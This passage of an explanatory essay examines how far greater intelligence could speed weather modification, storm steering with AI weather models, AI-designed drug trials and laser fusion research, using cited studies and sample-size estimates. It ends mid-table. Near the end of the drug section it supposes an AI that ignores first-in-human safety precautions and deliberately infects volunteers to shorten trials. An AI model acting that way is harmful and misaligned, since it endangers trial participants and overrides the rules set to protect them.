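Nobody had good measurements of the ice, however, so no amount of reasoning from the records could have settled how much the clouds contained. An aircraft was supposed to sample Debbie's high clouds on 18 August, but an engine fault kept it too low, and technical problems spoiled the samples on both days. Flights in 1969 and 1970 found considerable ice in three weaker storms, at temperatures where the seeding plan assumed liquid water. But this contradicted earlier data from Hurricane Gladys, and the method was unreliable. One poor sample appeared to be half ice at 11.5 °C above freezing.

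In February 1970 the advisory panel asked for the two kinds of observation that eventually settled the question. It gave top priority to measuring water and ice in the eyewall, and also requested flights through unseeded hurricanes like those through seeded ones. But the panel's first choice for the next season's field experiments was still to seed another eyewall, and the project had to find aircraft and instruments that could make the measurements. If the project had put the unseeded flights first and equipped them properly, it might have had its answer by the mid-1970s, about ten years earlier than it did. A superintelligent adviser could have argued for that plan more forcefully than the panel did, but the project would still have needed a few seasons of hurricanes and an aircraft that could reach the ice.

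## Steering storms with small, computed disturbances

Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by changing their clouds directly, but a hurricane is very hard to overpower. A fully developed one releases as much heat every 20 minutes as a 10-megaton nuclear bomb, according to Chris Landsea of the US National Hurricane Center (cited in Fortune, 2024). Some researchers have instead proposed disturbing the air slightly in a carefully computed place and letting the atmosphere amplify the disturbance. Greater intelligence would probably help most with this approach to changing the weather, because much of the difficulty would lie in working out where and when to disturb the air.

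### Chaos and the two-week limit

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in a forecast's starting state keep growing. In today's forecasts, they double in about a day. If errors of every size grew at that rate, each halving of the measurement errors would extend the forecast by another day, with no limit on how far ahead it could reach.

Tiny errors grow much faster than that, as Selz and Craig (2026) explain in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* They started a detailed physical simulation with errors a thousandth of the usual size, and the energy of those errors grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The growth begins in thunderclouds, whose positions become unpredictable within 6 to 12 hours. The errors then spread outwards, partly as waves, to larger and larger weather systems. After about two weeks, even the largest weather patterns are unpredictable.

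A short sum shows why the limit is finite. In a standard theory of turbulence, each time the scale halves, errors need only about 63% as long to spread to the next scale up. Suppose the last step, to the largest storms, takes five days. Then an error that starts in an arbitrarily small eddy reaches the largest storms after:

**5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days**

Forecasters haven't reached this limit yet. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the fast growth will dominate only once errors in the starting state are about a tenth of their present size. If errors double every day, that improvement would add about three days to a forecast.

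The same growth could help someone who wants to change the weather. At one doubling a day, a disturbance grows 128-fold in a week, but so do the measurement errors. A disturbance that starts out smaller than those errors will usually end up smaller than the uncertainty about where the storm would have gone without it. A disturbance with the shape that grows fastest can do better. In Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*, Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that using less energy means acting more days in advance, which makes the outcome less predictable.

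### Control without access to the true weather

In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed treating the weather as a feedback problem. Operators would observe the atmosphere, forecast it, compute a small disturbance that would lead to better weather, apply it, and repeat the cycle.

Most early computer tests of such ideas unrealistically assumed that the operators could forecast perfectly, however far ahead they looked. As Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, researchers would run a simulation, treat it as the truth, and compare it with a second run that included an intervention.

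Takemasa Miyoshi and Q. Sun removed that advantage in 2022 with the *control simulation experiment*. One simulation stands in for nature, and the control program receives only observations of it that contain random errors. The program uses these to estimate the current state, then runs an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. It uses the forecasts to compute a disturbance, which the researchers add to the simulated nature. Miyoshi and Sun based their disturbances on the difference between the best and worst forecasts in the ensemble. Their simulated nature was a system of only three equations, which Edward Lorenz had published in 1963.

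Sawada and colleagues applied the approach to a simulated tropical cyclone in a region 2,000 kilometres square, divided into 8 million cells. They made 101 slightly different starting states, picked one at random to represent nature, and used the other 100 as the ensemble. The storm developed for three days, and the program tracked it for four more. Then the program could intervene once an hour for 72 hours.

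The method borrows a standard forecasting technique. Suppose the storms in the ensemble with lower central pressure also have moister air to the north-west. A low pressure reading is then evidence of moist air there, so forecasters raise their estimate of the moisture there. Sawada and colleagues entered the pressure they wanted instead of a measured one. The storm's central pressure was about 955 hectopascals, and they entered 960, which would remove roughly a tenth of its pressure deficit. The technique returned a small change to the present air that should bring the pressure closer to 960 an hour later.

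The computed disturbance changed every variable at every point, so the team discarded the changes that nobody could make. They kept only the removal of water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 kilometres of the eye. They then tried six settings, each confining the removal to fewer places than the last.

Five of the six settings weakened the storm and substantially reduced its peak wind, while the sparsest failed. The program removed vapour about 250 kilometres from the centre, near the most active clouds. Less water then condensed in the eyewall, which released less heat. Nobody had given the program this mechanism. The storm began to weaken within a day with wide interventions and took longer with sparser ones.

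The treated area at any one time could be under 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 for an earlier proposal to weaken cyclones by cooling the sea. But the program still removed about 0.5 grams of vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, which Sawada and colleagues equate to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25% to 50%. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that is about 290,000 tonnes of water in an hour, a little less than the most productive seeding flight in Idaho brought down in 24 minutes. If that vapour had condensed, it would have released about 0.5% of the heat that a fully developed hurricane gives off in the same hour. The disturbance is therefore small relative to the storm but still large in absolute terms. A thin film on the water can halve evaporation under ideal conditions, but a crew would have to keep laying it in new places beneath a cyclone.

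The simulated conditions were also easier than those over a real ocean would be. The same model produced both the forecasts and the storm that stood in for nature, so the forecasts had no errors from wrong physics. The program received observations every hour from every second grid point, with errors of only 0.1 metres per second in wind and 0.1 °C in temperature. Sawada and colleagues leave estimating the success rate to later work, and they don't compare their results with removing the same amount of vapour from random places. They say they aimed to propose a method, not to show that cyclones are controllable.

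Miyoshi (2026), in *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect*, has since proposed a *duality principle*, which treats control as the mirror image of forecasting. Forecasters keep using observations to pull a model towards nature, while operators would use interventions to pull nature towards a chosen model run. RIKEN's *A New Principle for Controlling the "Butterfly Effect"* gives the example of a run in which a typhoon causes no damage. This could in theory allow control beyond the two-week limit, because operators would not need to predict what nature would have done a month from now, as long as they kept correcting it before it strayed far from the chosen run.

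Miyoshi's example shows that control and observation aren't exact mirror images. Lorenz's three equations have variables x, y and z. Intervening on z alone is enough to control the system, but observing z alone is not enough to track it. If x and y both change sign, z behaves the same, so observing z can't distinguish the two states. A real atmosphere has vastly more variables, and people can observe only some of them and push very few. Researchers have begun to move from toy systems to real events. *The real butterfly effect in control simulation experiments* (Mitsui, Okazaki and colleagues, 2026) studies the heavy rain that fell on Japan's Kanto and Tohoku regions in 2015.

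### Moving Hurricane Sandy

*Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026), the boldest recent proposal, suggests nudging the jet stream, the band of strong high-altitude wind that helps steer storms. The team tested the idea in Aurora, an AI weather model. They looked for places upstream of a storm where small differences in the flow grow fastest, then disturbed the simulated air once at two or three of them, several days before the storm's peak.

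Hurricane Sandy caused more than $62 billion in damage when it struck the US east coast in 2012. In simulations with the Aurora weather model, small disturbances introduced seven days before landfall moved its track by about 322 kilometres. Similar disturbances in the model raised the coldest temperatures of the 2021 Texas freeze by about 10 °C and cut the moisture in a 2022 atmospheric river (a long band of moist air) by about 5%.

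The nudges covered a small area but were strong, changing the air's temperature by 6.7 to 10.4 °C and its moisture by 2.3 to 3.4 grams per kilogram. Huang and colleagues describe this as simulated cloud seeding, which seems far too optimistic. Freezing one gram of cloud water per kilogram of air warms the air by about a third of a degree, so a warming of 6.7 °C would require freezing about 20 grams per kilogram. Supercooled clouds rarely hold more than one or two. Vapour settling on the new ice crystals would add perhaps another degree. Seeding might also make the clouds grow taller and condense much more vapour, but Stormfury relied on the same step and never demonstrated it. Emanuel also doubts that seeding is the best tool, because it works only in certain conditions.

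Huang and colleagues also report that controlling two of Lorenz's toy models took less than 0.03% of the system's energy in one and, most of the time, less than 2% in the other. These percentages don't transfer directly to a hurricane, but 2% of a hurricane's heat output would equal the energy of a 200-kiloton bomb exploding every 20 minutes.

Emanuel also objected that the new track still took Sandy dangerously close to Cape Cod and Nantucket. Qin Huang replied in Gizmodo that the aim was only to produce a measurable shift, and that a working system would keep correcting the storm's course towards the open ocean. Repeated correction is the right answer in principle, and it is how the simulated cyclone was weakened, but operators would need to be able to make large disturbances in many places at short notice.

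### Whether AI weather models get nudges right

AI weather models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures of accuracy and need far less computing power, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. This progress came from reusing archived data, and nobody had to intervene in a storm. Modern AI weather models typically learn from about 40 years of past weather, in which every situation comes with its outcome, so a developer can check millions of forecasts without waiting for new weather.

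Weather archives contain almost no examples of storms that someone deliberately disturbed, so a model can forecast undisturbed weather very well and still be wrong about what a disturbance would do.

Selz and Craig tested six AI models by giving them tiny disturbances, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, including Aurora, the disturbances showed no fast early growth. In the others they did, but the growth came from numerical noise, and in two models it vanished when the researchers used a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models designed to represent uncertainty also struggled to reproduce the rapid growth of small-scale errors.

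This flaw may be part of the reason the models forecast so well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the flaw to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The models learn how those motions affect large weather systems on average, without the rapid errors that come with them. The AI model Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward 24 hours or 1 hour at a time. The 1-hour version shows something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

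Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a model to run backwards, and it reconstructed past weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days. Models based on physical equations can't do this in practice, because friction and mixing erase information about earlier states, and tiny errors grow rapidly when the equations run in reverse. The AI model has evidently learned a smoother version of the atmosphere than the real one.

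These failures matter less for steering storms than they might seem to, because the nudges in *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* were strong, and AI models handle large disturbances much better than tiny ones. After about two days, errors in all the models that Selz and Craig tested grew at a realistic rate. However, a strong nudge in two or three small places still has to spread to larger scales, and the models are weakest in the early part of that process.

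The best evidence in the models' favour is *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Pu, Mu and colleagues, 2026). For 12 cyclones in the western Pacific, the researchers used an AI model called FuXi to find the disturbance that would grow most in five days. They put the same disturbances into WRF, a conventional model based on physical equations. For Typhoon Chanthu, which they examined most closely, the computed disturbance grew more than random ones of the same size in both models. It was about as large as the errors in current measurements, and it shifted the simulated storm's position by more than 1,400 kilometres in five days.

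This shows that a physics-based model agrees with an AI model about where the atmosphere is sensitive. It doesn't provide a practical way to steer a typhoon, because the disturbance reached air more than 2,000 kilometres from the storm. When Pu and colleagues limited the disturbance to a quarter of the energy, it shrank to within about 600 kilometres of the storm, and the storm's shift fell below 400 kilometres. Reliable control would also be hard, because an unlucky measurement error with the same pattern would move the storm just as far.

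Another problem is that a search for the best disturbance may find mistakes in the model instead of sensitive spots in the atmosphere. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) computed disturbances to reduce extreme rain in GenCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, for all 219 events in 2022 that met their threshold. An existing method for making weather models give wrong forecasts removed about 95% of the rain from the target areas, and in some cases the rain vanished with no effect on the surrounding region. Their own method kept the disturbed weather closer to what GenCast normally produces. It removed between 31% and 85% of the rain, depending on how strongly they applied it, and moved some of the rain to neighbouring areas, which is more believable. The disturbances also worked, at least partly, in the three cases they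 show from a second AI model, but the team has not yet tried them in a physics-based model.

A more intelligent AI would search more thoroughly, so it would find more of the model's mistakes as well as more of the atmosphere's real sensitivities. It could guard against those mistakes by accepting only disturbances that work in many different models, or by building a better model. But models can share mistakes, and the surest way to find those would be to test disturbances in the real atmosphere.

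### How many storms a test would take

Suppose someone had a working method and wanted to prove it. Researchers would compare each storm's behaviour with a forecast made just before the nudge, much as the Israel 4 team did with rain. Suppose the nudge lowers the peak wind by 10 knots, and forecasts of the peak wind have a typical error of 15 knots. If half the storms get no nudge, the sample-size formula gives 24.7 × 15² / 10², or about 56 storms. At three suitable storms a year, the trial would last nearly 19 years. Halving the forecast error would cut the trial to about 14 storms, or less than five years.

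The 15 knots is only an assumption, but Pu and colleagues report measured errors for storm tracks. Across their 12 cyclones, five-day forecasts missed by an average of 272 kilometres with FuXi and 382 kilometres with the European weather centre's conventional model. If the misses follow a bell curve in each direction, these averages correspond to standard deviations of about 217 and 305 kilometres along any one line. The table compares these standard deviations with the 322-kilometre shift that *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* reports for Sandy.

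| Outcome | Forecast error (spread) | Effect of the nudge | Storms needed | Years at three a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak wind, assumed error | 15 knots | 10 knots | 56 | 19 |
| Peak wind, error halved | 7.5 knots | 10 knots | 14 | 5 |
| Track, European centre's model | 305 km | 322 km | 22 | 7 |
| Track, FuXi | 217 km | 322 km | 11 | 4 |

Switching from the conventional model to FuXi halves the length of the trial without changing the nudge. But the track-error figures are probably too low, because the researchers selected 12 long-lived cyclones, and because the nudges for Sandy came seven days before landfall, when forecast errors are larger than they are at five days. If the seven-day error were one and a half times the five-day error, the FuXi trial would need about 25 storms, or eight years.

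Archives of past storms could also shorten the trial. Researchers can measure a forecast's typical error on past storms that nobody nudged, so in principle they could nudge every storm in the trial and compare the forecast errors with those from the archives. This would cut the number of storms needed to about a quarter, from 56 to 14 in the first row and from 11 to 3 in the last. The comparison is reliable only if the forecast is as accurate for the storms chosen for the trial as for the past ones. A similar assumption about natural changes in wind misled Stormfury's analysts, so choosing at random which storms to nudge would still be wiser.

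Huang and colleagues hope eventually to steer a storm that stays over the open ocean, far from any populated coast. They could start with ordinary low-pressure systems instead of hurricanes. These cross the North Pacific all winter, and nudging the jet stream should move some of them too, if it works at all. Each trial would give results within about a week, and a team might fit dozens into one season. Researchers could also follow each nudge from the start, as they did with the seeded snow in Idaho, because a patch of air 7 °C warmer than forecast is easy to detect. But first, someone would have to build a device that can heat the air that much over a large enough area.

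## Testing drugs designed by AI

A new drug spends about ten years in human trials, even though medical researchers usually have plenty of patients. Part of that time is spent waiting for patients' bodies to respond to the drug. The rest is spent finding patients, raising money, making decisions and getting permission, all of which people could in principle do faster.

### What the phases establish

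Before anyone takes a new drug, its developer tests it in cells and animals and asks a regulator for permission to test it in people. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to review the request. In *Phase 1*, researchers find out what dose people can tolerate and how their bodies absorb and clear the drug. In *Phase 2*, they give it to patients to look for signs that it works and to choose a dose. *Phase 3* is usually a randomized experiment, large enough to show whether patients benefit and to reveal less common side effects.

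The sizes and lengths of the phases in the table come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) calculated the pass rates from 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023.

| Stage | People | Usual length | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28.0% |
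| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55.0% |
| Regulator's final review | None | About a year | 91.8% |

Multiplying the pass rates gives 6.7%, so about one drug in 15 that enters Phase 1 reaches the market. For respiratory diseases the figure is 4.5%. The Phase 1 pass rate has fallen since 2006–08, when it was above 75%. Companies now often look for early signs of benefit in Phase 1 and drop the drugs that show none.

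Even the longest times in the table add up to only about eight years, but IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, puts the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025. It was 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), which attributes much of the delay to late decisions and unready teams between trials. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months.

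### Rentosertib, stage by stage

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how software from Insilico Medicine helped choose the drug's target and structure.

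One program ranked proteins by combining gene activity in patients' lungs with evidence from papers, grants and earlier trials. It favoured proteins that a small molecule could block and that nobody had tried to block in this disease. The enzyme TNIK ranked first. The company had tested the method by training models on data from before a certain date and checking whether they picked the targets that drug makers later pursued. This tests whether software can predict what the industry will try, but not whether it can predict what will help patients.

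A second program designed molecules to fit a pocket in the enzyme TNIK, whose shape other scientists had already measured. The first promising molecules blocked TNIK but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the chemists had to make and test more. Even the part of the project that AI accelerated therefore included several rounds of laboratory work.

| Stage | Dates | Months | Longest treatment per person |
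|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | Aug 2019 – Feb 2021 | 18 | None |
| Animal tests and permission | Feb – Nov 2021 | 9 | None |
| First human doses and Phase 1 | Nov 2021 – Apr 2023 | 17 | About a week |
| Phase 2a | Apr 2023 – Aug 2024 | 16 | 12 weeks |
| Gap before Phase 3 | Aug 2024 – Sep 2026 | 25 | None |
| Phase 3 and approval (expected) | Sep 2026 – 2029 or 2030 | 36 to 48 | 52 weeks |

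Insilico Medicine (2021) announced the first human dose on 30 November 2021, a very small one given in a trial of eight healthy volunteers in Australia. Phase 1 followed, with 78 volunteers in the main trial and a separate trial in China.

The company's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* reports that Phase 2a enrolled 71 patients in China. The trial randomly assigned each patient to a placebo or to one of three schedules: 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, or 60 milligrams once a day. The trial mainly tested safety, and the drug passed, although *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare cases of liver toxicity. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on 60 milligrams once a day and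 fallen by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo, according to Insilico Medicine (2026).

This evidence is encouraging but weak, because each group had only about 18 patients. The published 95% intervals ran from 11 to 186 millilitres for the 60-milligram group and from −116 to +76 for the placebo group. Together they imply a true difference between the groups of anywhere from about −10 to +250 millilitres.

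The Phase 3 trial should settle the matter. It aims to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, and the first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026. If half get a placebo and lung function varies as much as it did in Phase 2a, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 60 millilitres between the groups. That is half the difference seen in Phase 2a. The margin is sensible because promising results from small trials tend to overestimate the true effect. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

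The project would then last ten to eleven years from target to approval. The stage that AI accelerated took up about a seventh of that. Insilico says early discovery usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, so AI saved 12 to 30 months, or 8% to 20% of the time the project would otherwise have needed. Even if software had produced the finished molecule instantly, at least 8.6 years of work would have remained.

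Treatment takes up little of this timeline. The treatment periods of one week, 12 weeks and 52 weeks add up to 15 months, about an eighth of the total. Almost three quarters of the timeline is neither treatment nor AI-assisted design. Some of that remainder, such as the animal tests, also depends on biological processes, but most of the 25 months between Phase 2a and Phase 3 probably doesn't. In that period the company published its results, continued a second small trial in the United States and listed its shares in Hong Kong. It did save time by skipping Phase 2b, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports, but it has therefore started its largest trial knowing less about the best dose.

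### Whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often

Because 14 in 15 drugs fail, a higher pass rate could be worth more than faster design. In a widely cited 2024 analysis, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1 but only 4 of 10 passed Phase 2, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. The Phase 2 result is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

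The best newer evidence comes from comparing AI programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at similar companies. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives a Phase 1 pass rate of 75% for the AI programmes over the latest three years, well above their peers. The two groups did equally well in Phase 2, and too few AI drugs have finished Phase 3 to compare. The institute checked that each programme had used AI, which makes the comparison more trustworthy but limits it to fewer programmes.

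The pattern may arise because the phases test different things. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether its target matters in the disease, and AI has so far been better at designing molecules than at choosing targets. Another explanation, which *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes to Bender and colleagues, is that AI companies mostly work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are rarer anyway. Comparing AI-designed and conventional drugs for the same targets would help to distinguish between these explanations.

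If AI raised the Phase 1 pass rate from 47.3% to 75% and changed nothing else, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. Companies would save a lot of money on failures, but no drug would get through its trials faster.

There have also been failures. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS got no further than an early trial, and *AI in Drug Discovery* notes that Recursion found limited benefit from one of its drugs. A review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The FDA is expected to decide in early 2027 whether to approve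 zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, though people disagree about whether AI discovered it.

These results reveal little about what current AI can do. Rentosertib was designed with software from 2019 to 2021, and trials take so long that nobody will know for years how well drugs designed with 2026 models work in patients.

### Covid-19 and answers in months

Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus around 10 January 2020. Three days later, Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December. A perfect designer could have saved about three days out of more than eleven months. The design was quick partly because researchers had spent years studying related viruses.

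Testing was also far quicker than usual. Developers overlapped the trial phases instead of finishing one before planning the next. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed the data as they came in.

In the Phase 3 trial of the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, researchers randomly assigned 43,548 people to receive the vaccine or a placebo between 27 July and 14 November 2020. By then, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group had caught Covid-19 after the vaccine should have taken effect. With an effect that large, a few dozen infections would have been enough to rule out chance. The trial needed tens of thousands of people because fewer than 1% of the placebo group fell ill in the time available.

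The British RECOVERY trial tested treatments for people already in hospital with Covid-19. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020 and soon covered 176 hospitals. The trial randomly assigned patients to usual care or to usual care plus one of several drugs, so every drug could be compared with the same usual-care group. Doctors filled in a short online form, and the main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days. On 16 June the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. In the final results, 22.9% of patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those given usual care alone. Earlier in June, the trial had shown that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug then in wide use against Covid-19, did not help.

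The calendar-time formula, applied to a single round, shows where the speed came from.

| Trial | Cases needed (n) | Cases per month (r × m) | Months to collect them | Lag (L), months | Total, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, Phase 2a | 71 patients | 5.5 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| RECOVERY, dexamethasone | 6,425 patients | 2,400 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Pfizer–BioNTech, Phase 3 | 170 infections | 63 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

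The equal totals are a coincidence. RECOVERY actually announced its result after 2.9 months, because most patients had joined in April and completed their 28 days of follow-up before enrolment closed. It needed 90 times as many patients as the rentosertib trial, because dexamethasone's effect on deaths was small relative to chance variation, but it recruited them more than 400 times as fast. A single hospital recruiting at RECOVERY's average rate per hospital would have needed 39 years to enrol as many patients.

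Lung fibrosis is much rarer than Covid-19 was in 2020, but a lack of patients doesn't explain the slow enrolment. Ren and colleagues cite a US rate of 6.8 new cases per 100,000 people a year, which comes to about 23,000 new patients. If one in 20 of them joined a trial, the 320 places in Phase 3 would fill in about 100 days, though treatment would still take 52 weeks.

### Ways to go faster

A *surrogate outcome* is an early measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. Using one shortens L, sometimes by years. Lung capacity is a surrogate, since patients with fibrosis mainly want to live longer and breathe more easily. Regulators have approved fibrosis drugs largely because the drugs slowed the decline in lung capacity.

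The best-known failure of a surrogate involved heart-rhythm drugs. After a heart attack, people who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so doctors expected them to save lives and prescribed them widely. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, enrolled patients after confirming that the drugs suppressed their extra beats. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The organisers stopped testing the two drugs in 1989.

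A better reasoner might have been less confident, because doctors already knew that such drugs could occasionally set off dangerous heart rhythms. But working out whether the drugs prevented more deaths than they caused would have required a very good model of damaged hearts, which nobody had. Doctors learned the answer from the trial in about two years.

Surrogates are safer for rejecting drugs than for approving them. A company that relies on a misleading surrogate in Phase 1 may discard a useful drug, but if a regulator relies on one for approval, people can die. A developer could also use a surrogate to choose quickly among dozens of candidates, then wait for the slow outcome only with the best few.

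*Simulated patients* could mean software that predicts how each patient would have fared without the drug, which is the control-variate method again. If the predictions explained half of the variation in lung function, the rentosertib trial would need 160 patients instead of 320. That would save up to half the enrolment time but would not shorten the 52 weeks. More ambitiously, the term could mean software that simulates the drug's effect on the body and replaces the trial. This would require knowledge that researchers lack, which is why 72% of drugs fail in Phase 2.

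Larger parallel trials look like the surest improvement, because RECOVERY has shown that they work. They would also help with the glut of candidates that AI is producing. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares Phase 2 to a slow toll booth where even a Ferrari has to queue. Testing 15 drugs at once against a shared placebo group would be like opening more booths. But Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, doubts that AI will soon negotiate with hundreds of hospitals, enroll patients and monitor data, which he sees as the expensive part. A much more capable AI could presumably do most of that, if the hospitals would deal with it.

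Some rules delay a drug's approval without producing information, such as a rule that a review can't begin until the last document arrives. Governments removed several of these in 2020 with little harm. Other rules make regulators wait for biological effects to appear. Before authorising a Covid-19 vaccine, the FDA wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of follow-up after their last dose, because serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. Dropping that rule would have allowed an earlier decision, but any side effects would have taken just as long to appear.

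Governments sometimes approve a drug before it has been through large trials. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 after testing it on only 76 people, and a later trial suggested that it worked well. A vaccine from the German company CureVac used the same basic technology as Moderna's and also looked promising in early tests, but results in 2021 from a Phase 3 trial of about 40,000 people showed that it was only 48% effective. A government that had approved the CureVac vaccine without that trial would have given its population a much less effective vaccine than it expected.

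Rules can also protect the people in the first human tests. In 2006, doctors in London gave six men a new antibody within about 90 minutes, and all six suffered organ failure. Waiting a day after the first man would have spared the other five. An AI that didn't care about its test subjects could ignore such precautions, and it could deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. It could then cut a project like rentosertib from more than ten years to perhaps two, if it controlled enough patients and clinics and the drug worked the first time. It would gain much less with a drug meant to prevent dementia or slow ageing, because the outcome takes many years to appear. For those drugs, the main hope is that better methods of measurement will replace the slow outcome, as Amodei suggests.

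## Fusion ignition and the limits of simulation

If researchers could simulate a drug or a seeded cloud accurately enough, they wouldn't need to test the drug on patients or wait for a storm. Bodies and clouds are hard to simulate because nobody has a complete model of either. Laser fusion is a much more favourable case for simulation, because physicists know the underlying laws, have some of the largest computers in the world, and can tell from a single number whether an experiment worked.

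### How the laser makes fusion

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, completed the National Ignition Facility (NIF), the world's most energetic laser, in 2009. The laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) describes what happens in a shot. The laser's 192 beams enter a small metal cylinder called a *hohlraum* and heat it to more than 3 million °C. The cylinder's walls give off X-rays, which blow away the surface of a capsule inside it, about 2 millimetres across. The escaping material drives the rest of the capsule's shell inwards, as exhaust drives a rocket. The shell crushes a layer of frozen deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fuse into helium. If the fuel is hot and dense enough, the helium nuclei heat the fuel around them and the burn spreads.

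The National Academies define *ignition* as a gain greater than one, meaning the target releases more fusion energy than the laser delivered to it. A power station would need a much higher gain. Omar Hurricane (2023), chief scientist of the fusion programme, notes that the laser stores 300 to 400 megajoules (MJ) of electrical energy to deliver about 2 MJ of light.

### The predictions and the first campaign

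Early calculations greatly underestimated the energy needed for ignition. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, recalls that the physicist John Nuckolls expected about 1,000 joules of laser light to be enough, but it took two million. Nuckolls had only a pencil and a one-dimensional model. By 2008 the laboratory had far better models. In *Planning for the National Ignition Campaign on NIF*, Lindl (2008) predicted that a 1.22 MJ pulse could produce more than 1 MJ of fusion energy, and planned the first attempt for 2010.

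The laboratory rehearsed the campaign in simulation. A "red team" secretly altered the physics in the computer model, rolling dice to decide how far to shift quantities such as how well the capsule material absorbs X-rays. Most of the shifts reflected uncertainties of 10% to 20%. With the altered physics, the standard target failed to ignite. A "blue team" saw only simulated measurements, with realistic errors, but still tuned the laser to the required precision. The exercise was good preparation for known uncertainties, but the red team could alter only what the model already contained, and its simulation was two-dimensional.

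The National Ignition Campaign ended in September 2012 without ignition, after nearly three dozen shots with frozen fuel, according to *Modeling Ignition Experiments and the Role of Mix*. The *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* reports that installing and testing equipment took about half of the campaign's three years.

The laser worked very well. Crandall (2012), in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, blames the simulations, which had predicted that the targets would ignite or at least heat themselves substantially. To match the observed implosions, modellers had to correct the X-ray drive by up to 60%, though a better description of the capsule material later reduced the correction to about 20%. The design called for an implosion speed of 370 kilometres per second, but above 300, capsule material mixed into the fuel and spoiled the reaction. The reviewers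 worried that the codes were "of limited utility in choosing the next set of experiments".

Later work showed where much of the missing energy had gone. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a 2016 analysis of one shot from March 2012. The shot's neutron count corresponds to about 1.2 kilojoules of fusion energy, roughly a thousandth of the goal. The analysts simulated the shot repeatedly with different flaws.

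| What the simulation includes | Neutrons (trillions) | Multiple of the measured number |
|---|---|---|
| A perfectly even implosion | 33,000 | 79 |
| Uneven X-rays only | 3,900 | 9.3 |
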